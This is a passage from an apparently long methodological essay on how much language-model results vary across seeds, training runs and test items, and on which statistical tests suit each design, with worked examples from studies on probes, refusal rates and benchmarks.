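Selection can also bias a comparison in which nobody discarded a seed. In the ALBERT experiment, Khurana and colleagues tried two learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) for the runs with weight averaging and chose between them using the same 872 sentences they later used to compare accuracy. The runs without averaging had one fixed setting. Over the nine seeds, averaging appeared to improve accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. If results at the two learning rates varied by chance about as much as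 results between seeds did, choosing the better one would add 0.18 points by itself. The actual variation may have been smaller, but the gain was little more than one sentence in 872, so even a small selection effect could account for much of it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the mean and SD over all seeds. If they have to select a single model, for example to release it, they can measure it again on fresh data with fresh noise, so that the luck that led to its selection doesn't affect the new estimate.

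### Different outcomes, different spreads

Even an accurate seed SD applies only to the outcome measured. In a preprint, Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to the weights of Meta's chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested both its capabilities and its refusal of unsafe requests. The coefficient of variation across seeds (the SD divided by the mean) was 67.6% for refusal and under 13% for the capabilities.

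One SD either side of the mean thus covers a fivefold range for refusal, from 0.32 to 1.68 times the mean. For a capability with a coefficient of variation of 13%, the range is 0.87 to 1.13 times the mean. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds. Measuring refusal to the same relative precision as that capability would therefore take about 27 times as many seeds, so a number that is enough for a mathematics score may be much too small to support a claim about safety.

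The size of this contrast may be misleading because a coefficient of variation rises when the mean falls, even if the scatter stays the same. For example, a refusal rate that averages 10% with an SD of 6.8 points has a coefficient of 68%, but a capability score that averages 60% with the same SD has a coefficient of 11%. If noise had removed most refusals, the high coefficient might partly reflect how few were left.

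The SDs are also estimates. If each came from five seeds, the 95% interval for refusal's coefficient would lie above 40%, and the interval for a capability with an estimated coefficient of 13% would lie below 37%, leaving only a narrow gap. With three seeds each, the intervals would overlap.

Results also depend on how the test is scored. Badkur and Dak heavily disturbed one component of the model and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The model retained 47.4% of its performance when scored by the probability it assigned to each answer, but only 4.4% when it had to write its answer out, mostly because the scoring program could not extract an answer from 93.1% of its replies. A seed SD measured with the first kind of scoring would therefore be a poor estimate of the seed SD under the second.

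Within a single experiment, Reblitz-Richardson's four data splits also show that the spread depends on the outcome. At step 5,000, the SD across splits was 3.5% of the mean for accuracy and 19% for critical noise. For the onset step it was 31%. The seed SD of critical noise also fell during training, from 1.57 at step 6,000 to 0.12 at step 36,000. Researchers therefore have to measure the seed SD separately for each outcome and at each checkpoint they compare.

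### When the published seed is the worst

A single-seed result can understate how well a model performs. Abu Ayyash (2026), in *Three-Phase Transformer*, proposed a change to the architecture of language models that divides a model's activations into three groups. The test model was tiny, with 5.5 million parameters, and had a published perplexity of 13.90 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Abu Ayyash then trained the same model from four other sets of random starting weights, keeping the data seed unchanged. All four did better, with perplexities of 13.79, 13.83, 13.84 and 13.89. The mean of the five was 13.85 and the seed SD was 0.046.

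A seed fixed in advance has a one in five chance of being the worst of five, so this was not unusually bad luck. The published figure is 1.1 SDs from the mean, about where the worst of five usually falls. Abu Ayyash had selected this version of the model because it beat two others with that same seed, which should, if anything, have made the figure too favourable. Before the extra runs, no one could tell from 13.90 whether it was lucky or unlucky, or by how much.

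An unlucky seed can also mislead. A version of the model with four groups scored 13.87 with the published seed and appeared to beat the version with three. However, the three-group version's average over five seeds is slightly better than 13.87. The four-group version has been run only once, so it is still uncertain which version is better.

The extra runs support the paper's largest claim for this model. A standard model of similar size had a perplexity of 17.06, more than 3 points worse, and a seed SD of 0.046 can't account for that gap unless the standard model is far more variable. The smaller claims are less secure. Abu Ayyash describes an improvement of 0.07 from one component as "small but real", based on one run with it and one without. If those runs vary independently, the difference between them has an SD of 0.046 × √2, or 0.065, so chance alone would often produce a difference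 of about 0.07. The two runs shared a seed and may have varied together, which would make the difference more reliable, but only more pairs of runs could establish that.

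## Choosing what to repeat and how often

Extra seeds help only if they vary something the claim depends on. The table lists the usual sources of randomness, starting with those that take the fewest resources to repeat.

| Source of randomness | What one more repeat requires | Claim that the repeats can test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise draw | Adding fresh noise to saved activations | This trained probe fails at this noise level |
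| Probe start | Training the probe again on the same sentences | Probes trained on these sentences fail at this level in this model |
| Data split | Dividing the sentences differently, then training and testing again | The result doesn't depend on which of the sentences trained the probe |
| Fine-tuning run | Fine-tuning the same checkpoint again | Fine-tuning this checkpoint on this text makes it fragile |
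| Pre-training run | Training the model again from random weights | This training recipe produces fragile models |
| Model within a family | Training or obtaining another model from the family | This family is fragile |

Repeating a probe with a new seed takes minutes on a laptop, but repeating a pre-training run takes far more computation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times. Each run used 16 of Google's TPU chips for about four and a half days, or 1,728 chip-hours. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) put one pre-training run of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Adding models from the same family often requires no training, since developers often release several sizes that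 anyone can download.

Many models choose each token of an answer partly at random. The seed for those choices is another source of variation that is easy to test repeatedly, and its effect can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The tests were small, and on two of them a single question was worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. Averaging 20 runs reduces an error of 15 points to 3.4 and only requires running the model again.

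For linear probes, a researcher can remove the two sources of variation that take the least compute to repeat, which are the noise draws and the probe's starting point. The exact formula for accuracy under noise replaces the noise draws. The starting point stops mattering if the researcher uses logistic regression (the usual kind of linear probe), adds a small penalty on large coefficients and trains until the coefficients settle. That problem has only one best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point.

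Probes that stop training earlier can reach different solutions. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) trained probes to identify who is supposed to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", using 100 passes through the data, no penalty and three probe seeds for each of seven models. The published seed SD of accuracy ranged from 0.000 for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct to 0.064 for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, whose three probes scored 0.479, 0.604 and 0.625. Those SDs divide by the number of seeds. Dividing by the number minus one, as is usual for a small sample, raises the Gemma figure to 0.079, or nearly four of the 48 test sentences. Llama's SD is zero because all three probes got 30 sentences right, though not necessarily the same 30.

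### The unit of replication

A claim's unit of replication is what a researcher must repeat independently to test it. Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. "This copy of OLMo-2 1B tolerates less noise than that one" is a claim about two artifacts, so repeating the measurement on both is enough to test it. An engineer choosing between two downloaded models for an imprecise chip needs only those repeated measurements. Testing "This training recipe produces fragile models" requires more training runs, because the claim is about a procedure. A thousand noise draws on one checkpoint would measure that checkpoint's behavior precisely but would not show how another training run would turn out.

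Pseudoreplication means counting repeats of the wrong unit as independent evidence. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that interpret images and video, shows how to avoid it. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL-8B with three seeds and found an SD below 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured. The model always gave its most probable answer, so changing the seed could have little effect. They add that this variation is "not a basis for judging whether two models differ", because all three runs answered the same questions. The runs also used the same trained model.

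Retraining can show much more variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. The usual error bar for the 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, but the variation between runs was about twice as large. When the researchers had previously compared training methods, they assumed that a second run of the same method would give the same score.

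Repeating the fine-tuning run is not always enough. New runs on the moral statements and the Darwin prose would support a claim about only those two texts. To claim that moral statements in general make a model more fragile than ordinary prose does, a study would also need other collections of moral statements and prose by other writers.

### The variance of a difference

Suppose that a researcher compares the mean critical noise of two models. For each model there are R training runs, P probe seeds per run and D noise draws per probe. The variance of the difference is

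Var(difference) = 2(σ²run/R + σ²probe/(RP) + σ²draw/(RPD))

Here σrun is the SD between training runs, σprobe the SD between probe seeds within a run, and σdraw the SD between noise draws for one probe. All three are SDs of the measured tolerance, while σ without a subscript is the strength of the noise. The formula assumes that all the seeds are independent and that both models have the same SDs. It contains a 2 because both models then contribute the same amount of error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the variance.

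R divides all three terms, because a new training run also brings new probes and new noise draws. P divides only two terms, and D only one. The standard errors below use invented values of 0.6 for σrun, 0.8 for σprobe and 0.3 for σdraw, with ten draws per probe.

| Training runs per model (R) | Probe seeds per run (P) | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.86 |
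| 3 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.59 |

With one training run per model, the standard error cannot fall below 0.85 (0.6 × √2), however many probe seeds are used. Three runs with one probe seed each give a smaller standard error than one run with a hundred probe seeds, even though results vary more between probe seeds than between training runs in this example. The number of noise draws hardly matters. With one run and four probe seeds, reducing the draws from ten to one raises the standard error only from 1.02 to 1.04.

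When R is 1, the researcher can't estimate σrun. A standard error calculated from the probe seeds alone would be 0.57 with four seeds and 0.11 with a hundred, but the true values are 1.02 and 0.86. Adding probe seeds therefore shrinks the published error bar much faster than the actual error, so a study of a single run can become more misleading as it uses more seeds.

With two or more runs, the researcher averages all the measurements from each run into one number and treats those averages as the data. Their SD already includes the leftover error from probes and draws. To estimate σrun by itself, the researcher takes the variance between the run averages and subtracts the variance between probe results within a run, divided by P. In the example with four probe seeds, the variance is 0.522 between run averages and 0.649 between probe results within a run. The estimate of σrun² is therefore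 0.522 − 0.649/4 = 0.36, so σrun is 0.6. With only a few runs, the variance estimate is very rough and can be negative.

The formula also helps to divide a budget. If a training run costs c_run and a probe seed c_probe, the standard error for a given budget is lowest when

P = (σprobe/σrun) × √(c_run/c_probe)

leaving aside the noise draws. If a run costs 100 times as much as a probe seed, the best number in the example is about 13 probe seeds per run. The money left over should go to more runs. This formula takes no account of the need to estimate σrun, so a researcher should plan at least two runs per model even if the arithmetic favours spending everything on one.

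The assumption of equal SDs does not hold for the probes of Lu and colleagues. If the SDs differ, the researcher should calculate the variance of each model's mean separately and add the two. The more variable model should also get more seeds. When a repeat takes the same compute for both models, the most efficient numbers of seeds are proportional to the SDs. Based on the published figures, the Gemma base model would need about six probe seeds for every one used for the Llama-3.2-1B base model, whose SD was 0.010. Both SDs come from only three seeds, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

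### Error from the choice of test sentences

More training runs can't remove the error that comes from testing every run on the same sentences. If those sentences happen to suit one model, they will suit it in every run. New data splits help only partly, because they rearrange the same collection. A claim about moral language in general therefore also needs enough sentences or, better, a second collection that someone else wrote.

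Sellam and colleagues handle both kinds of error with the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result might vary by drawing new samples from the existing data, allowing repeats. The Multi-Bootstrap samples training runs and test items separately, then recalculates the difference. After 1,000 such draws, the spread of the differences approximates the error from both sources. If each pre-training run has several fine-tuning seeds, the method averages over them first.

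Leaving out either source can make an uncertain result look convincing. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 pre-training runs for each. They measured how closely the model's choice of "he" or "she" for 60 occupations correlated with the actual proportions of men and women in those jobs. One method lowered this correlation by 0.064 more than the other. When they resampled only the training runs, this advantage disappeared or reversed in 0.5% of resamples (p = 0.005). Resampling only the occupations gave a p-value of 0.053, and resampling both gave 0.132, so the advantage could easily have been due to chance.

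Whether scores vary more with the training seed or with the sample of questions depends on the test. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that the SD across seeds was generally well below the 95% interval calculated from a single run by treating the questions as a random sample. However, that interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Dividing the published intervals by 1.96 gives the standard errors, and the seed SD is larger than the standard error on 5 of the 14 tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the seed SD is 0.87 points and the standard error is 0.55. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, they are 0.21 and 0.47. A researcher can't safely ignore either source of variation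 without measuring both.

### How much training runs vary

How much pre-training runs vary depends on what one measures. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each seed set the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, as were the results of probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment. The probe results are encouraging for anyone who studies fragility with probes, but the study did not measure the probes' critical noise.

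Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers. They scored more than two SDs from the average on at least one task, and they were the only runs in which the training loss (the model's error on its training text) suddenly jumped. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, so testing only the small sizes would have given a researcher no warning. If one run in five goes wrong like this, three runs will include no bad one about half the time, and their SD will then be misleadingly small. If the three do include a bad run, it will dominate both the mean and the SD. The true rate is very uncertain, since two in ten is consistent with anything from about 3% to 56%. Checking the training loss for jumps is an easy precaution, at least for models whose developers publish it.

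Even the normal runs often gave different answers to the same questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the same-sized model trained with seed 0. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the Fleiss' kappa in the ALBERT experiment. By the end of training, Cohen's kappa was only about 0.5.

Larger models have had fewer repeats. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to test how well small experiments predict which training text works best. They combined 25 data recipes (different selections and mixtures of text) with 14 model sizes and three seeds. Only the largest models, with 1 billion parameters, had three complete runs. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the planned training. Among the complete runs, the SD was as high as 2 percentage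 points of accuracy for some recipes on most tasks. With an SD of 2 points, the difference between two recipes has a standard error of 2.8 points with one run each and 1.6 points with three runs each.

Repeating the experiment on a smaller model would cost less, but the result may not hold for the larger one. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking training-text recipes at 150 million parameters picked the better recipe at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. That is accurate enough to be useful for choosing training text, where a wrong choice between two similar recipes does little harm, but an error rate of one in five is high for evidence that a difference exists in the larger model. Rankings of noise fragility may also not carry over equally well.

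Chang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of different sources of randomness, using the same 25 recipes. They gave each of the three 1-billion-parameter runs per recipe the same further training (post-training) twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each item in a shared safety test, and correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise in each rate.

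| What the two models share | Mean correlation across test items |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pre-training seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pre-training run | 0.779 |

Which items a model fails on depends much more on the particular pre-training run than on the recipe. Two models from the same recipe differ in which items they fail on almost as much as two models from different recipes. By analogy, findings about which layers are fragile or which sentences fail first might need repeated pre-training even more than findings about average tolerance do, but this is an untested guess.

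The recipe had more influence on how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the models' average failure rates to the recipe, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are rough (95% intervals of 12–70%, 16–59% and 11–37%) and depend on which recipes were chosen. A more varied set would have increased the recipe's share. Similarly, in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) found that the share of variance due to the language of a question fell from 26% to 5% when the analysis left out one of eight languages.

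The same data suggest how best to divide six models between pre-training runs and post-training seeds. With one model, the standard error of a recipe's average failure rate was 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pre-training runs, each with one post-training seed, reduced it to 1.99. Splitting the error variance in the proportions above gives an SD of about 2.7 points between pre-training runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. Six post-training seeds on a single pre-training run would therefore leave a standard error of about 2.9, compared with 1.8 for two seeds on each of three runs and 1.4 for six pre-training runs with one seed each.

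Using the same seed again doesn't recreate the same model. Chang and colleagues twice repeated one pre-training run with its original seed, starting from identical weights. Models from runs with the same seed had a mean correlation of 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.985 within one pre-training run and 0.814 between runs with different seeds. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of the text also made no detectable difference. Runs with the same seed probably diverge because processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding errors differ and grow as training continues. Researchers therefore need to repeat the pre-training run itself and treat the seed only as its label.

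### Using the same seeds for both models

Cheaper seeds are different, because the same seed can give both models the same test conditions. If one data split puts the hardest sentences in the test set, it is likely to lower σ* for both models, and the effect mostly cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If results from the same seed have correlation ρ, and both models have seed SD s, then

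Var(difference for one seed) = 2s²(1 − ρ)

When ρ = 0.75, using the same seeds halves the standard error compared with using independent seeds. Independent seeds would need to be four times as numerous to match that precision. Using the same seeds makes no difference if ρ is zero and increases the standard error if ρ is negative.

Suppose that model A has critical noise of 5.0, 6.2 and 7.1 under three data splits, and model B has 5.9, 7.2 and 7.9. Each model's results have an SD of about 1, so treating the two sets as independent gives a mean difference of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.84. But the differences within each split are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, which have an SD of only 0.1, so the standard error of their mean is 0.06. To get this smaller standard error, the researcher has to subtract within each split before calculating the SD, because the SD of the differences can't be calculated from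 the separate SDs of A and B.

Pairing is especially useful when both conditions start from the same checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues also trained each of their 25 BERT models further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The measure of gender bias ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this treatment and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the ranges overlapped considerably. But comparing each model with its own treated version showed an average decrease of 0.162 (p = 0.001). The same design would suit the moral and Darwin texts. Fine-tuning separate copies of several checkpoints on each text would show whether the difference in fragility recurs across starting models.

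Researchers can pair any two models by using the same sentences and data splits. Using the same noise draw makes sense for two checkpoints from one run, or for two fine-tuned copies of one model, because each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. But in models from different families, the layers may have different numbers of activations, and even if the numbers match, the tenth activation in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Giving two families the same pre-training seed is unlikely to help, since even two runs of one recipe with the same seed were little more alike than runs with different seeds.

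Pairing also doesn't extend the result to the models' training recipes. In the three-split example, the standard error of 0.06 applies only to the two trained models. If σrun is 0.6, the standard error for a claim about their recipes is still at least 0.85.

### When each family has only one checkpoint

Most developers release only one pre-training run of each model, and outsiders can't afford another, so it is safest to limit claims to the named models and not extend them to their training recipes. Several checkpoints from one run can't replace several runs, because they share all the training before the earliest checkpoint. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints smooths out short-lived fluctuations in training but does not reduce σrun.

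A researcher may be able to estimate σrun without training anything, by measuring critical noise in public PolyPythias and DataDecide models that differ only in their seed. Three runs of one recipe would give a very poor estimate, with a 95% interval from about half the measured SD to six times it. Pooling the 1-billion-parameter runs from all 25 DataDecide recipes would narrow the interval to between 16% below and 24% above the measured SD, if the recipes have similar SDs. The larger uncertainty is whether an SD from these models applies to a different family, which might be much bigger and have a different architecture.

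Another option is to calculate how much variation between runs it would take to account for the difference. When researchers scaled the noise to the activations, one Ai2 model tolerated about 1.2 times as much as another. If each model's tolerance typically varied by 13% from one pre-training run to the next, the standard error of that comparison would be as large as the difference. For the raw ratio of 2.3, the variation would have to be about 59%. Readers can then judge how plausible such variation is, although the raw ratio is also confounded by activation scale.

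When one family has several runs and the other only one, Sellam and colleagues advise treating the single model as a fixed point and reporting where it falls in the distribution of the others. They compared the original BERT with their 25 new versions on ten language tests. It fell within the range of the new versions on most tests, but it beat them all at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. If the original were just another run of the same procedure, it would have a 2/26 chance (about 8%) of falling outside the range of the other 25 on any one test, so ten tests would produce about 0.8 such results on average. Finding at least two is therefore mildly surprising, and Sellam and colleagues suggest that differences in the training setup may have contributed as well as chance.

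When a claim is about a whole family, each model counts as one repeat, even if it was trained only once. Because tolerance may change with size, the researcher should compare models of similar size across the two families and treat each pair as one result. If the families did not really differ, the same family would do better in all of four pairs one time in eight, and in all of six pairs one time in 32. Testing more sizes gives better evidence than running more seeds on one size, but testing versions of the same model with different post-training does not, because they all come from the same pre-training run.

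## Turning seed variation into a decision rule

### The endpoint rule

A researcher who has measured two models or checkpoints over several seeds has two averages and two seed SDs, and must decide whether the averages really differ. The endpoint rule Reblitz-Richardson used on OLMo-2 1B requires the four-seed average of critical noise to fall between steps 7,000 and 30,000 by at least 1.0 and by more than each checkpoint's seed SD. On the sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, the average fell from 4.65 to 2.46, a drop of 2.19. The seed SD was 0.84 at step 7,000 and 0.28 at step 30,000, so the result passes.

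The minimum of 1.0 reflects a judgement that smaller falls are not worth reporting, even if they are real. The SD condition is meant to rule out chance, but it does so less well than it appears to.

### How often chance would pass the rule

The SD condition compares the fall with the scatter of single results. Averages scatter less than single results do, so a t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error instead. If both checkpoints have seed SD s and n seeds, the standard error is s√(2/n), and

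t = gap/(s√(2/n))

A gap larger than s therefore means t > √(n/2), which is 1.41 with four seeds. If critical noise had not really changed, t would exceed 1.41 about 10% of the time. Researchers usually accept a false-positive rate of 2.5% or 5% for a one-sided test.

The true rate is a little lower than 10%, because the fall has to exceed the larger of two measured SDs, and these are rarely equal. If single results follow a bell curve with the same true SD at both checkpoints, the exact rate is

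∫ φ(z) F(2(n − 1)z²/n)² dz, for z from 0 to infinity

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve, and F(x) is the chance that a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below x. The chi-squared distribution describes how much a measured variance varies by luck, and F is squared because both SDs have to be small enough. With two seeds, the answer can also be found without the integral. The size of the gap and the two SDs have the same distribution, so the gap is the largest of the three one time in three. Half of those gaps are falls and half are rises, which gives one in six.

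| Seeds per checkpoint | t that the SD condition requires | False falls, if the gap must exceed the pooled SD | False falls, if it must exceed both SDs | 95% limits for the true SD, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 21.1% | 16.7% | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 14.4% | 10.6% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 10.4% | 7.4% | 0.57 to 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.69 to 1.8 |

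With four seeds, the SD condition alone would accept a false fall about 7% of the time. That rate hardly depends on whether the true SDs are equal, and is still 7.0% if one checkpoint has no seed variation.

The required minimum lowers the rate further, but the size of the reduction depends on the true SDs because the minimum is a fixed amount of noise, 1.0. If the true SDs were 0.84 and 0.28, as measured, the difference between the two averages would have an SD of 0.44, and chance would produce a fall of 1.0 or more only 1.2% of the time. If the true SD were 0.84 at both checkpoints, the rate for the whole rule would be about 3.6%. If it were 3 at both, the minimum would exclude almost nothing and the rate would return to 7%.

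With many seeds, the rule has the opposite fault. It usually rejects a real difference smaller than one seed SD, because adding seeds shrinks the standard error but not the seed SD. Suppose that critical noise truly falls by 1.2 and the seed SD is 1.5. With 100 seeds at each checkpoint, t would be about 5.7, which is strong evidence of a fall, but the rule would still reject the fall more than nine times out of ten.

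A researcher might still have a reason to require a gap larger than the seed SD. If the gap equals the SD, one new run of each condition will put them in the right order only 76% of the time, so the difference is of little use to someone who can run each condition only once. But that requirement concerns practical size, so it belongs with the minimum gap, and the test for chance should use the standard error.

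### How uncertain an SD from four seeds is

The SD condition uses the measured SDs as if they were exact. With four seeds, the 95% limits for the true SD run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value, or 0.48 to 3.1 for the SD of 0.84 at step 7,000. The upper limit is well above the fall of 2.19, so based on the published data, the true SD could fail the condition. It probably meets it, because if the true SD were 2.19, four seeds would give an SD of 0.84 or less only about 7% of the time.

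Neighbouring checkpoints suggest that 0.84 is low. The seed SD was 0.95 at step 5,000 and 1.57 at step 6,000, and the true scatter is unlikely to have varied that much within 2,000 steps. Averaging the three variances gives an SD of 1.17. The same four data splits produced all three SDs, so the average carries less than three times the information of one checkpoint, but it is a reasonable check on an unusually small SD. The fall also passes the rule with an SD of 1.17.

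### Testing the published fall

Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming equal SDs, which suits these data because one SD is three times the other. Its standard error is

√(0.84²/4 + 0.28²/4) = 0.443

so t = 2.19/0.443 = 4.9. The degrees of freedom, which reflect how much information the SDs rest on, come to 3.7. They are close to 3, the number for a single set of four results, because nearly all the scatter comes from step 7,000. If nothing had changed, a difference this large in either direction would arise about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). Replacing 0.84 with the pooled SD of 1.17 lowers t to 3.7.

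The 95% interval for the fall in critical noise runs from 0.9 to 3.5. So the evidence that critical noise fell is good, but the evidence that it fell by at least 1.0 is weaker than the measured fall of 2.19 suggests. The endpoint rule doesn't reflect this weakness because it compares the measured fall with the minimum without accounting for the error in the measurement.

Reblitz-Richardson used the same four data splits at every checkpoint, so a paired test would be better than Welch's, which treats the eight results as independent. A paired t-test divides the average of the four falls by SD/√4, where SD is the standard deviation of the falls. It has three degrees of freedom, only slightly fewer than Welch's 3.7.

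Exact paired results require the four separate falls, but the published SDs set limits on them. If the results at the two steps have correlation ρ across splits, the SD of the falls is

√(0.84² + 0.28² − 2ρ × 0.84 × 0.28)

This is 0.56 if ρ is 1, 0.89 if it is 0, and 1.12 if it is −1, which gives t values of 7.8, 4.9 and 3.9. With three degrees of freedom, t must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so the fall passes a paired test whatever the correlation.

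The result is also less secure because all four splits come from the same 200 sentence pairs, with 160 for training and 40 for testing. Their results share many sentences, so they will vary less than results from four new collections would. A common adjustment for repeated splits replaces 1/n in the variance of the average with 1/n plus the ratio of test to training data. Here the sum is 0.25 + 0.25, which doubles the variance and divides t by 1.41. The fall is then still significant at the 5% level unless ρ is below about −0.35, which would be odd for results that share sentences.

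The fall therefore passes stricter tests than the one required. However, these tests address only whether the fall is due to chance, not whether it comes from a change in the size of the activations. On the standard probe's sentences, a fall in raw critical noise disappeared once Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to that size.

### Choosing another test

The right test depends mostly on what the researcher repeated.

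| What the researcher has | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Several independent runs of each model | Welch's t-test |
| The same seeds or splits for both models | Paired t-test |
| One run of most models, and repeats of a few similar ones | A threshold based on a pooled seed SD |
| One trained copy of each model, and many test sentences | A bootstrap of paired differences |
| Ten or more training runs per model, each with several probe seeds | A hierarchical bootstrap |
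| Written answers with no single score | A permutation test on the answers |
| A claim that two models do not differ | An equivalence test |

### Thresholds from a pooled seed SD

Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 language models with 54 tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Most tokenizers had only one model in the main comparison. Repeating every pre-training run would have taken too much computing, a common problem, so they trained repeats for five tokenizers, changing only the random starting weights. They pooled the five standard deviations across seeds and used the result to judge differences between models that they had trained once.

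The paper uses two thresholds. For a single language, it calls a difference "larger than seed variation" if it exceeds one seed SD. This is a very weak requirement. The difference between two runs has an SD of √2 times the seed SD, so two runs that differ only in seed will be more than one seed SD apart 48% of the time.

Meister and colleagues compared 25 pairs of tokenizers that differed in one design choice. For averages over 31 languages, the difference within a pair had to be at least twice the SD of a difference, or 2√2 ≈ 2.83 seed SDs, and 18 pairs passed. If the seed SD were known exactly, the two-sided false-positive rate for each pair would be 4.6%, but the pooled SD has only seven degrees of freedom, which raises the rate to 8.6%.

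With seven degrees of freedom, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 3.34 seed SDs, and 16 of the 25 pairs reach that threshold. The two that drop out, at 3.08 and 3.22, are the only evidence that one way of standardizing characters (Unicode's NFC form) lowers prediction error by more than run-to-run variation. Correcting for the 25 comparisons raises the threshold to about 6.8 seed SDs, and 12 pairs still pass. The main findings still hold. For example, training a tokenizer only on English text raised the error by 20 to 33 seed SDs.

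Pooling would help fragility studies too. With seven degrees of freedom, the 95% limits for the SD are 0.66 and 2.0 times the estimate, compared with 0.57 and 3.7 times for four seeds. But the models must have roughly the same seed SD. In OLMo-2 1B, the seed SD of critical noise ranged from 1.57 to 0.12 across checkpoints, so a single pooled SD would be badly wrong. A pooled SD also leaves out sources of randomness that the repeats held fixed. Meister and colleagues kept the order of the training text the same in all their repeats, so their SD may understate how much complete reruns would vary.

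### Bootstrapping paired differences

A bootstrap is useful when the outcome has no simple formula for its standard error, as with critical noise computed from a whole set of sentences. To keep the comparison paired, the researcher calculates critical noise for both models on each resampled set of sentences and takes the difference. The middle 95% of these differences gives the 95% confidence interval.

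Reblitz-Richardson reports such intervals for two fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B, one trained on the short moral statements and the other on fables and fairy tales. The copy trained on tales had higher critical noise, by 1.34 in raw units (95% interval 0.24 to 2.47) and by 0.44 after RMS normalization (0.01 to 0.91). Both intervals exclude zero, but each copy came from a single fine-tuning run, so resampling could not include variation between runs. Even a little of that variation would extend the normalized interval, which starts at 0.01, past zero.

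Bootstrapping over seeds is a mistake when there are only a few. If four paired differences are all positive, every resampled mean is also positive, so the interval must exclude zero. Even with no real difference, all four would have the same sign one time in eight. A nominal 95% bootstrap interval from four seeds is only about half as wide as the interval from a t-test, and it contains the true difference roughly 80% of the time.

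A hierarchical bootstrap resamples each level of the experiment, first training runs and then probe seeds within each chosen run. It can also resample the test sentences, as in the Multi-Bootstrap of Sellam and colleagues. The method needs enough runs because with one run per model, the interval includes no variation between runs, and with three, the bootstrap understates the standard error by about 18%.

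### Testing changes in written answers

Noise may change what a model writes without changing any convenient score. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces a test for whether a change to the prompt or the model alters the answers by more than the model's own randomness does.

1. Collect k answers from the original system and k from the changed one.
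2. Turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and use these to measure how similar any two answers are.
3. Compare two sets of similarities: those between pairs of original answers, and those between an original and a changed answer. The distance between the two distributions is the effect size.
4. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one)/(1 + B).

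The shuffling works because the labels "original" and "changed" would be arbitrary if the change had no effect. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent. For the same reason, a researcher who compares training runs with different seeds has to shuffle whole runs, keeping each run's probes and noise draws together.

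Shuffling also needs enough units to produce a small p-value. Eight independent results, four per model, can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With four paired differences, the researcher can only switch their signs, which gives 16 combinations and a minimum one-sided p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. Four paired seeds therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if all four differences favor the same model.

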